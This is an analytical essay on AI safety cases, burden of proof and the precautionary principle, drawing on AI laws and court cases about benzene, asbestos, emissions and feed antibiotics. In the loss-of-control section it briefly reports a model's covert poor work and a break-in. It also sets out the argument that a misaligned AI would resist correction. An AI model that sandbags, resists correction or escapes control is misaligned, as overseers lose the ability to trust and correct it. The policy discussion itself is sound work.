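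A safety case requires more than the frontier safety frameworks that SaferAI scored. A framework might require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. In a safety case, the company would also have to explain why a model that cannot yet do those things is safe enough to release. Showing that it had followed its own policy would not be enough.

Buhl and colleagues give the example of a developer that must show its model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and adds a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools. Once the model's abilities exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

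They do not claim that this sketch would be good enough for a real system, and one reason it would not be is its target. No existing test could support a probability as low as 1 in 10 million, since experts' estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic alone differ 200-fold. To show that it had met the target, a developer would need the same estimate of risk that its critics cannot supply. The developer could more easily show that it had adopted every reasonably practicable safeguard, but Buhl and colleagues want safety cases to be about outcomes rather than lists of practices.

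*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two colleagues, describes four arguments a developer could use: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is becoming harder to make as models pass the tests that used to show they lacked dangerous abilities. The others depend on knowing how well controls work or how a model will behave, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

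Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that proposals for AI safety cases have departed from the practice they cite as their model. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start developing a system, use it to explain how their decisions made the system safe, and revise it until the system goes out of service. The AI proposals concentrate on the moment of release and mostly argue that a finished model is safe because its testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

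This is a serious problem because a hard test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Feakins and colleagues want developers to include earlier decisions, such as changing how they train a model to limit its ability to help with weapons. They also want managers to consider, before building a new kind of model, whether it might reason in ways that people cannot follow. They find faults in the arguments too, such as a template that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining why that evidence is enough.

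Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers who leave out the methods other industries use cannot cite those industries as a reason to adopt safety cases. That seems right, although the record of those industries is also uncertain. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. AI developers also often don't know which training decisions make a model safer, so a fuller account of those decisions might still contain a lot of guesswork.

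Safety cases can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had missed the danger that probably caused the fire. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its writers already believe. A developer that writes its safety case after deciding on a release date runs the same risk, so the quality of the independent review matters at least as much as the duty to write a safety case.

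### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

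SB 53 requires a developer to explain its approach to catastrophic risk, but not to persuade the state that its safeguards are sufficient. A company with a weak framework can comply by publishing it and keeping to it. If the attorney general sues, the state must prove the violation. The law does put a burden of proof on the developer in whistleblower retaliation cases. Once a whistleblower shows that speaking out contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

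New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law much closer to SB 53. The amended Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

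Even under the original prohibition, New York would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, and the dispute about probabilities would have made that difficult. A duty to demonstrate, like the one in COMAH, would have let the state act on a gap in the developer's case.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to offshore safety regulation. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Those that neither follow an approved code of practice nor comply with a European standard must show the European Commission that they have met their obligations by other adequate means. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, whereas an offshore operator needs the regulator's acceptance before it can run a platform.

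### The objection that no such duty exists

Most frontier developers have no legal duty to prove that their safeguards are adequate before releasing a model. A critic who cites COMAH is describing a law she would like to apply to AI, and a developer could fairly object if accused of breaking a rule that no legislature has passed.

Section 3 of the British Act might already apply in part to AI developers, since it covers every employer whose business may affect the public. Its wording could cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. But lawmakers wrote the Act long before general-purpose AI existed. A court would have to decide whether a developer exposes the public to a risk when a criminal misuses its model, and might not extend the law that far.

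The lack of a legal duty affects what the state may do to a developer. It has much less effect on a finding that the safeguards are unproven, because that finding is about evidence. An engineer can find that nobody has calculated a bridge's load even in a country that doesn't require the calculation. Whether the city should then have to close the bridge depends on the law and on the cost of closing it.

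### Whether a duty to prove safety would amount to a ban

If nobody yet knows how to show that the most dangerous future systems are safe, a regulator that required developers to show this before release would in effect ban those systems. Developers could not get around the ban by working harder or spending more, because the methods do not exist.

Supporters of the British approach can reply that "reasonably practicable" has never required proof of zero risk. Under section 40, an employer has to prove only that it could not reasonably have done more. A developer could try to do the same without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. It would list the known safeguards and show that it had adopted each one or an equivalent, or that the cost of doing so would have been grossly disproportionate. At a chemical works, the search for further measures ends when neither side can find another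 that looks reasonable.

This answers the objection for most of the safeguards that critics say are missing. Independent reviews of safety tests exist and are affordable, so requiring one would not ban anything. But HSE also holds that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and that an operator must stop an activity that creates such a risk unless it can reduce the risk. A developer that had adopted every practicable safeguard might still be unable to show that the remaining risk was tolerable.

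AI that automates research may be in that position. In its policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot guarantee the safety of such systems by itself. A strict duty to demonstrate safety could well amount to a ban on these systems until someone develops better methods. Short of a ban, a regulator could limit a new model to a small group of customers while the developer collected more evidence, much as ONR let Hunterston operate for a few months at a time. Limited release is less useful against a model that might escape its developer's control before any customer uses it.

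### The presumption in favour of freedom

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on governments that want to impose restrictions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they appeal to the liberal principle that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle matters most when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly. In their example, a government that restricts the release of open models would have to ask the people and companies who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative danger.

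Most liberals also accept that freedom does not include an unlimited right to endanger others. HSE observed in 2001 that the public increasingly expected industry to justify the risks it imposes, especially if the consequences could be catastrophic or irreversible. Someone who would die in an AI-assisted epidemic has not agreed to the risk, and may benefit little from the model that made it possible.

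Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of that and still object to a similar duty for AI. Reasonable people agree that chemical works can explode and that Legionnaires' disease can kill, but many deny that AI might cause human extinction. A law requiring developers to disprove that risk would settle the dispute against them in advance. British law partly avoids this problem by requiring the prosecution to prove a real risk before the employer has to prove anything.

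The same approach would give different results for different AI dangers. A ban on open models to prevent extinction depends on a belief that reasonable people reject, but asking a developer to justify its cyber safeguards doesn't, because attackers already use AI to break into computer networks. Requiring a company to explain how it protects the public also restricts its freedom far less than requiring it to get permission before every release, so a government needs less agreement about the danger to justify requiring an explanation.

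## The precautionary principle and its limits

Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection against serious harm. This does not directly answer the objection from uncertainty, because the principle covers when to take protective measures, not when to find existing ones inadequate. A regulator could accept both the principle and the objection by requiring a safeguard today while thinking it too early to call anybody's safeguards inadequate.

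### Three versions of the principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from using a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Regulators have since applied the idea well beyond the environment.

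This is a weak form of the principle. It rules out one excuse for delay without requiring any particular measure, and it doesn't cover measures that cost too much for what they achieve. It would bar a developer from refusing an outside audit merely because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, but not from refusing because the audit would find nothing useful.

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in the United States, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. Their statement, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, holds that if an activity threatens health or the environment, precautionary measures "should be taken" even before scientists have fully established cause and effect. It also shifts the burden of proof to "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

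Shifting the burden of proof means that a company must meet some standard of proof that its product is safe before going ahead, but that standard need not be absolute certainty. This gives the company a reason to study its product, whereas a company that can sell a product until somebody proves it dangerous may prefer not to investigate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which opponents first offer some evidence of serious harm and the company then supplies information about safety. British prosecutions of employers follow roughly this order.

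### HSE's working model

HSE explained how it uses the principle in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. HSE first separates ignorance from uncertainty. Analysts are ignorant if they don't know about something that affects the risk, and the remedy is to consult people from many fields early and openly. They are uncertain if they know what affects the risk but cannot say precisely how likely or how bad the harm is. Uncertainty can have several sources:

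- **Knowledge:** the statistics are sparse or contain random errors. The Active Site trial had this problem, since so few participants finished. Analysts can vary the doubtful figures to see which ones matter, then do more research on those.
- **Modelling:** analysts may have misunderstood how the harm comes about. HSE's example is a crack growing in the wall of a pressure vessel, which engineers can model in several ways. When nobody can test the rival models, HSE relies on expert judgement and on careful selection of the experts. Threat models for loss of control are in this position.
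- **Limited predictability:** small differences at the start lead to very different results. The course of an epidemic, for example, may depend on whom the first few patients meet.

HSE's policy is to invoke the precautionary principle when both of these conditions hold:

1. There is good reason, from evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis, to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely.
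2. The information about consequences and likelihood is too uncertain for a normal risk assessment to continue with enough confidence.

A regulator can show good reason by pointing to a similar activity known to be dangerous, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm could happen, peer-reviewed if necessary.

HSE's policy is for cases where there is good reason to believe in the harm but nobody can assess the risk properly. Much of the objection from uncertainty therefore supports precaution. A developer who argues that the probabilities are disputed, the threat models unvalidated and the tests immature is arguing that the risk can't be properly assessed. The better that argument, the more the case for precaution depends only on whether there is good reason to believe in the harm.

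When HSE invokes the principle, it replaces the missing estimate with a credible scenario. If scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, HSE can assume that it does and control it strictly. The scenario may be the most likely bad outcome or the worst possible one, depending on how uncertain the risk is. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal account by Holmes, an HSE official, gives the example of genetically modified organisms. When their likelihood of causing harm was very uncertain, regulators could assume that working with them was highly dangerous and require strict controls.

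HSE also refuses to treat "absence of evidence of risk" as "evidence of absence of risk", but it adds that a thorough and persistent search that finds no evidence of a risk may be some indication that the risk is absent.

Britain's system for limiting workers' exposure to chemicals, as the Health and Safety Executive described it in 2001, shows how a regulator can act without knowing a safe level. When a scientific committee could identify a concentration at which it judged the risk to health minimal, it recommended that as the limit. For many substances that might cause cancer or asthma, it could find no reliable threshold, so another committee recommended a limit based on what good practice could achieve, taking cost into account. Similarly, a regulator could require AI safeguards to be as strong as the best ones that testers have attacked, without first deciding how much dangerous ability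 in a model is safe.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits its own caution by checking whether a precaution would create another danger. It acknowledges that decisions based on unrealistic worst cases overestimate risks, alarm the public and can cost far too much. But it also warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which comments on the government's impact assessments, expects departments that invoke the precautionary principle to show that their reasons for intervening are robust and proportionate.

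### The two conditions applied to AI

AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening, so there is good reason to expect serious harm from them. For ordinary break-ins, though, analysts have records of past attacks, so the uncertainty may not be great enough to require the precautionary principle. A regulator can treat these attacks as a normal risk and ask which safeguards are reasonably practicable. The principle is more useful for an attack that cuts off a country's power for weeks. Nobody has good figures for such an attack, but NotPetya was similar enough, on a smaller scale, to justify taking the risk seriously.

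AI-assisted biological attacks meet both conditions for precaution. Terrorists have tried to use biological weapons, and models help novices with the planning. The uncertainty is also severe, since forecasts of a human-caused epidemic vary widely. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit to novices, but it was small and used models from 2025, so it falls well short of a thorough and persistent search for such a benefit. If several large trials with current models also found no significant benefit, the reason for precaution would be much weaker.

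It is harder to say whether loss of control meets the first condition. No similar technology has caused a catastrophe by escaping its makers' control, so the case must rest mainly on a theoretical explanation. One is that a very capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist correction, because its developers would change the goal if they could. The break-in at Hugging Face and GPT-6 Astra's covertly poor work give some support to the early steps of this argument, but experts who know it well disagree about the later ones.

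There is good reason to believe that a model outside its developer's control could do serious damage, for instance by breaking into other companies' networks. Whether there is also good reason to believe that it could cause human extinction depends on how much testing a theory needs before it counts as sound. A regulator may not have to settle that question, because better isolation of the computers on which developers test their models guards against both outcomes, and the risk of serious damage may be enough to justify it.

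Philosophers have tried to say how plausible a danger must be to justify precautions. Hopster writes that nobody should take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful", which he says Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". European judges made a similar distinction in the *Pfizer* case, about antibiotics in animal feed. Shue's requirement excludes fantasies, but it gives little help with a detailed theory that many experts accept and many others reject.

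### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models refer to the principle by name. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly for risks where the scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment". In that passage, they conclude only that companies should consider trends in research and adoption when identifying risks. This could lead a company to look for more dangers, but it does not require the company to stop anything.

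The code's detailed commitments are more demanding. A company may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that don't reveal the model's full abilities, for improvements after the assessment, and for attackers who get around the safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must reduce them before proceeding, which may mean restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. It must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and explain what would make that justification fail.

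These commitments allow for the uncertainty in Premises 2 to 4 without accepting Premise 1. Companies must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but they may use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. When they are uncertain, they should leave a wider margin, and they still have to make a decision.

The code is also weaker than it looks because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them. Signing is voluntary, as the chairs who led the drafting note in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Act still binds companies that do not sign.

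*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that risk frameworks based on precaution fit older AI systems better than language models, and that governments should regulate specific applications case by case. This is a fair criticism of laws that sort AI applications into risk levels in advance, since nobody can list everything people will do with a chatbot. It is less persuasive for catastrophic risks, because someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using an application that a regulator could have singled out.

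### Gardiner and the least bad worst case

Philosophers have tried to turn precaution into a precise decision rule. One candidate, which Tokson favours for AI, is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would be absurdly cautious if applied to every decision. Suppose option A is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while option B is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects A because 6 is better than 5. Yet if things have a 99% chance of going well, A is worth 6.99 on average and B is worth 14.9.

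The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under certain conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
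4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner gives the everyday example of buying insurance. A homeowner pays a premium she will hardly miss to be sure that a fire won't ruin her.

Real AI safeguards fit this model badly. Developers lose little by adopting a filter on questions about pathogens, but the filter cannot guarantee that no epidemic will happen. The worst outcome is the same with or without it, so maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes, gives no reason to prefer the filter. A complete and permanent worldwide halt to AI development would come closer to a guarantee, but it would give up benefits that many people care a great deal about. Gardiner's rule supports neither measure very well, even though most people would call the filter a sensible precaution.

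In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Steel makes the related objection that when all of Gardiner's conditions hold, the decision is so easy that other rules usually give the same answer, so these cases do not show how to decide hard ones. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single rule can capture precaution and using safety practices in navigation as examples.

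Two rules that both seem precautionary can also contradict each other. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to the animals that drink there. Scientists hold three different views about what would happen:

| Choice | Only treatment saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
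| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the decision-maker should do nothing, since the worst result of doing nothing (−12) is better than the worst result of treating the lake (−17). Minimax regret instead compares each result with the best she could have achieved in the same circumstances. Treating the lake could leave her at most 5 points worse off than the best choice, but doing nothing could leave her 7 points worse off, so under this rule she should treat it.

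A pause in AI development could resemble the iron acetate. It might prevent a catastrophe, or it might delay useful medicines and fail to stop a rival developer from causing the catastrophe. People who want to be cautious can therefore disagree about a pause even if they agree about every possible outcome.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for caution. One is ambiguity aversion, which means assuming that unknown probabilities are unfavourable. The other is giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Better evidence about AI could remove the first reason but not the second.

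### Sunstein's objection and Steel's answer

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that the precautionary principle is either trivial or incoherent. The weak form only allows people to act before they have complete proof, which everybody already accepts. The strong form requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Because regulation nearly always creates possible risks of its own, the strong form would forbid both regulating and not regulating.

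AI safeguards can easily produce this conflict. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may slow a vaccine researcher, and a pause could cause deaths by delaying treatments or letting less careful companies take the lead.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is less trivial than Sunstein thinks, because people do use uncertainty as a reason for inaction. Cohere did so when it left several dangers off its list, which might be defensible if the evidence is thin enough.

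Some replies to the charge of incoherence do not work. One is to ignore any risk that falls below a fixed standard of evidence. Steel points out that the precaution's own dangers may also meet that standard, in which case the conflict returns. Another is to consider only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent. A surgeon who reasoned this way about giving every patient antibiotics would consider infection but ignore the risk that overuse breeds resistant bacteria, which is a good reason to hesitate.

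Steel's own answer starts with what he calls the meta-precautionary principle: uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. It does not choose a measure, but it excludes ways of deciding that uncertainty could paralyse, such as a cost-benefit analysis that nobody can begin without exact probabilities. To choose a measure, the decision-maker has to specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed, and what precaution to take. The precaution must then be proportionate, which for Steel means passing two tests:

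- **Consistency:** the rule that justifies a precaution must not also forbid it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the decision-maker should prefer the less costly.

Suppose a government adopts a rule to prevent any action with a scientifically plausible way of causing 100,000 deaths. The rule might justify a narrow filter on instructions for making pathogens. The filter could hinder some research, but it is hard to see how it would kill 100,000 people, especially if vetted scientists could still get full access.

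The same rule would have trouble justifying a ten-year pause. If the pause delayed treatments that would have saved 12,000 people a year, it would lead to more than 100,000 deaths in nine years. That is plausible too, so the rule would forbid both the pause and the development it is meant to stop. If the government demanded stronger evidence of harm, the case for the pause might fail before the case against it, because the evidence that delaying medicines leads to deaths is probably better than the evidence for an AI catastrophe. A defender of the pause could instead raise the threshold of harm to, for example, a billion deaths, which delaying medicines could not plausibly cause. She would then have to show that a catastrophe on that scale is plausible, and that the pause would not make it more likely by helping careless rivals.

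Steel's answer shows that precaution can be coherent, but much depends on how the decision-maker sets the thresholds. Precaution works best for targeted safeguards, whose side effects are much smaller than the disasters they are meant to prevent. The EU code has a similar aim. Samwald and colleagues encourage companies to develop ways of reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledge that this takes more technical work than cruder methods.

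### How often precaution has been a false alarm

A practical worry about precaution is that it leads governments to regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), explain how they reached that number and describe the cases.

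To count as a false alarm, a case had to involve a government measure against a suspected risk. Later evidence also had to show, with a confidence of at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. The four that qualified, all American, were:

- a decision in 1971 to plant extra corn because officials expected a crop disease to return
- a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977
- the mass vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
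- officials' reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, which can kill germs

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. In most of the others, no government had acted, critics had considered only part of the risk, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another.

Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and articles, several of them by critics of regulation. Nobody drew a random sample of rules, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which precautionary rules prove unnecessary. The selection could make the result more impressive, since critics presumably chose what they thought were good examples, but the result gives no information about the many rules that never attracted a critic.

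The definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm. Scientists can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless, so an unnecessary rule may stay in the unsettled group for decades. If all roughly 29 unsettled cases were false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to about 33, more than a third of the list.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers counted many highly uncertain risks as "real". He says they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and possible statistical links as proven causes. This is like assuming that a chemical causes cancer and then citing the assumption as evidence. His criticism doesn't establish how many false alarms there were, but it suggests that four is closer to a minimum than a reliable count. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced" is too strong.

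The swine flu case also shows that an unnecessary precaution may still have been reasonable. In early 1976 a new strain of flu, similar to the one that killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign caused some deaths.

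The 1957 flu pandemic cost the United States about $7 billion and 70,000 lives. Even on the financial cost alone, and leaving out the vaccine's side effects, $135 million would have been a fair price for a 2% chance of preventing another pandemic like it. The officials' mistake may have been giving too little thought to one adviser's more flexible plan, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed his idea, though some members reportedly rejected it during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long.

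AI developers can often choose a course they can later change. A company can add a filter now and relax it if better trials show that the model gives attackers no real help. It cannot recall a model once people have downloaded the weights, so the argument for waiting is stronger before a company releases them.

### Precaution and findings against developers

Precaution cannot support a finding of excessive risk. A regulator who assumes a chemical causes cancer in order to set controls has not shown that it does. Similarly, a government that prepares for an AI-assisted epidemic has not shown that one is likely, and a critic cannot cite those preparations as evidence that a developer's models are too dangerous.

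The precautionary principle is more useful for supporting a finding that safeguards are missing. Under the principle, a company cannot justify having ignored a serious danger on the grounds that scientists still disagreed about it. The reviewer still has to show that the missing safeguard works and is worth its cost, since even the Rio Declaration's version of the principle covers only cost-effective measures.

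A reviewer does not need the precautionary principle to find that a developer has not proved its safeguards adequate. The burden-shifting form of the principle also bars the developer from going ahead until it supplies the missing evidence. But a legislature or regulator has to adopt that form first, and a critic cannot impose it just by citing the Rio Declaration.

Governments can take precautions without finding fault with anyone. A regulator could require every frontier developer to release new models in stages while testers study them, without deciding that any company's safeguards are inadequate. She would have to show that the delay is proportionate to the danger. If she wanted to fine a company for poor safeguards, she would need evidence about that company.

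In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both added protections without confirming that their models needed them. If critics treated this as an admission that the earlier safeguards were inadequate, companies would have a reason to wait for proof next time. The EU code tries to avoid that problem when something has gone wrong by having signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

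## Cases in which uncertainty defeated or delayed a finding

Governments that take precautions on incomplete evidence sometimes lose in court, and those defeats are the best precedents for the objection that uncertainty rules out a finding of inadequate safeguards. None of the judges in the cases below required proof that a disaster would happen. Their requirements depended on the law and on how burdensome the precaution was.

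### The benzene limit

Benzene is a common industrial chemical, and workers who breathe a lot of it can get leukaemia. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut its limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case.

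OSHA had ample evidence of harm at high exposures but very little at 10 ppm. A Dow Chemical study found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when about 0.2 would be expected, and none of the three men seemed to have breathed more than 9 ppm. But Dow's researchers warned that all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals.

OSHA thought it didn't need better evidence. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a cancer-causing chemical was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then to set the lowest limit companies could meet. An industry witness calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA rejected this figure without producing one of its own. It expected companies to spend $266 million on equipment, roughly $200 million on first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that, to reduce the exposure of about 35,000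 workers.

Five of the nine justices voted against OSHA. Four of them agreed that the law allowed OSHA to regulate only "significant" risks, because a workplace can be safe without being free of risk. OSHA had to find a significant risk at 10 ppm before it could lower the limit, and could not instead make industry prove that 10 ppm was safe.

In a passage that only two other justices joined, Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but didn't have to calculate the exact probability or come close to "scientific certainty". He said OSHA could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, even at the risk of protecting workers too much. It could also require monitoring and medical tests where exposure was below the limit, to find out whether its assumptions were right.

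The Benzene case supports part of Premise 1, since a regulator under a similar law would need some idea of the size of the risk. But Stevens left a lot of room for judgement about what size is significant. He thought a 1 in a billion chance of death was clearly insignificant and that a reasonable person might call 1 in 1,000 significant. If the experts' 1.25% annual chance of an AI-assisted epidemic held for a 45-year working life, and every epidemic were the smallest size the study counted, each person would have about a 1 in 140,000 chance of dying, which falls between Stevens's two figures.

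OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) brought back the 1 ppm limit, and this time it stayed in force. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), OSHA had more data by then and predicted 10 deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, which is ten times the risk in Stevens's example.

*Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay* estimates that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 will eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths. At the industry witness's rate, nine years of delay would have caused about three deaths. The higher estimate includes some workers who breathed more than 10 ppm, which the old limit already prohibited, so the delay does not account for all of those deaths. Still, the industry's figure was probably much too low, and OSHA might have shortened the delay by making its best estimate of the risk in 1978.

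### The asbestos ban

In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned nearly all asbestos products in stages. Its advisers had reviewed more than a hundred studies, and asbestos was already proven to be deadly. EPA expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit still overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

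The law at the time required EPA to control unreasonable risks with the "least burdensome" measures that were adequate. The Fifth Circuit held that EPA had to justify its choice, and that a ban needed more justification than any milder rule. EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action. It had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, and it had refused to assess the substitutes for asbestos, some of which also cause cancer.

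The judges also objected that EPA counted only the lives the ban would save by 2000, then cited the uncounted lives it would save after that date to justify very expensive parts of the ban. For example, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives by 2000, at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each.

The whole ban's cost per life saved was much lower, at about $2 million to $5 million. If averting a death is worth an illustrative $10 million, ignoring inflation since 1989, the whole ban passes the break-even test with a disproportion factor of 1. The pipe ban fails with a factor of 1 but passes with a factor of 10, so a British regulator might have been able to defend it even though an American court found it absurdly expensive.

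EPA lost because it had not shown that anything less than a ban on asbestos would be inadequate. Doubt about whether asbestos is dangerous played little part. Someone who wants to halt AI development faces the same difficulty, since outside audits, better security and limited releases might reduce the risk enough. A reviewer who argues that a developer should adopt one of those less restrictive measures has a much easier case to make.

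EPA could still ban asbestos products that were no longer made, and it asked the Fifth Circuit (1992) to clarify which ones those were. But Rothschild (2024) writes that EPA did not try to use this power to ban a chemical again under the original law, which people came to regard as a dead letter. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. The 1991 ruling therefore no longer governs American chemicals, but it is a warning about how much a law can require before a ban.

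### Greenhouse gases from cars

In 2003 EPA cited uncertainty about the science of climate change when it refused campaigners' request to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate vehicle pollution that, in its judgement, "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA also argued that voluntary programmes already existed and that regulation might weaken the president's position in talks with developing countries.

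The US Supreme Court (2007) rejected these reasons by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v EPA*. The challengers had to show that EPA's refusal was arbitrary, but EPA had to give reasons that were relevant to the question in the Act. If the uncertainty was "so profound" that EPA could not make a reasoned judgement about whether the gases contribute to global warming, it had to say so. A preference for waiting because of "some residual uncertainty" was irrelevant. The majority did not decide whether EPA had to find that the gases were dangerous.

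Scalia (2007), dissenting, complained that the majority had left EPA only one acceptable reason for putting off a judgement. He would have let the agency wait on any reasonable ground. His view is closer than the majority's to the objection from uncertainty, because it treats waiting for better evidence as an ordinary administrative choice.

The ruling applies only when a law requires an agency to make a judgement, so it does not oblige anyone to judge AI developers. But the majority's reasoning is also useful outside the law. Anyone who calls a finding premature should say which judgement the uncertainty prevents. Uncertainty about human extinction may well prevent a judgement about how likely extinction is, but it does not prevent one about whether an attacker can get past a particular model's safeguards for less than $300.

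EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger the public, then rescinded that finding in February 2026. States and campaigners are challenging the rescission, and their case was still pending in August, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post critical of the challengers.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers used to give animals small, regular doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, making a related human medicine ineffective. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew its approval of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the only maker of virginiamycin, challenged the decision in court.

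Nobody had shown that the drug's use on farms had made a human infection untreatable, and the EU's scientific committee had advised that it posed no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer asked for the ban to be suspended until the case was over, but the president of the Court of First Instance (1999) refused, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health.

The court upheld the ban in September 2002. It held that EU institutions may act before the "reality and seriousness" of a risk are fully apparent. They may also depart from their scientific advisers' advice if they explain why and have scientific evidence of their own. But they may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. The court described such an approach as "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified", as quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on its decisions.

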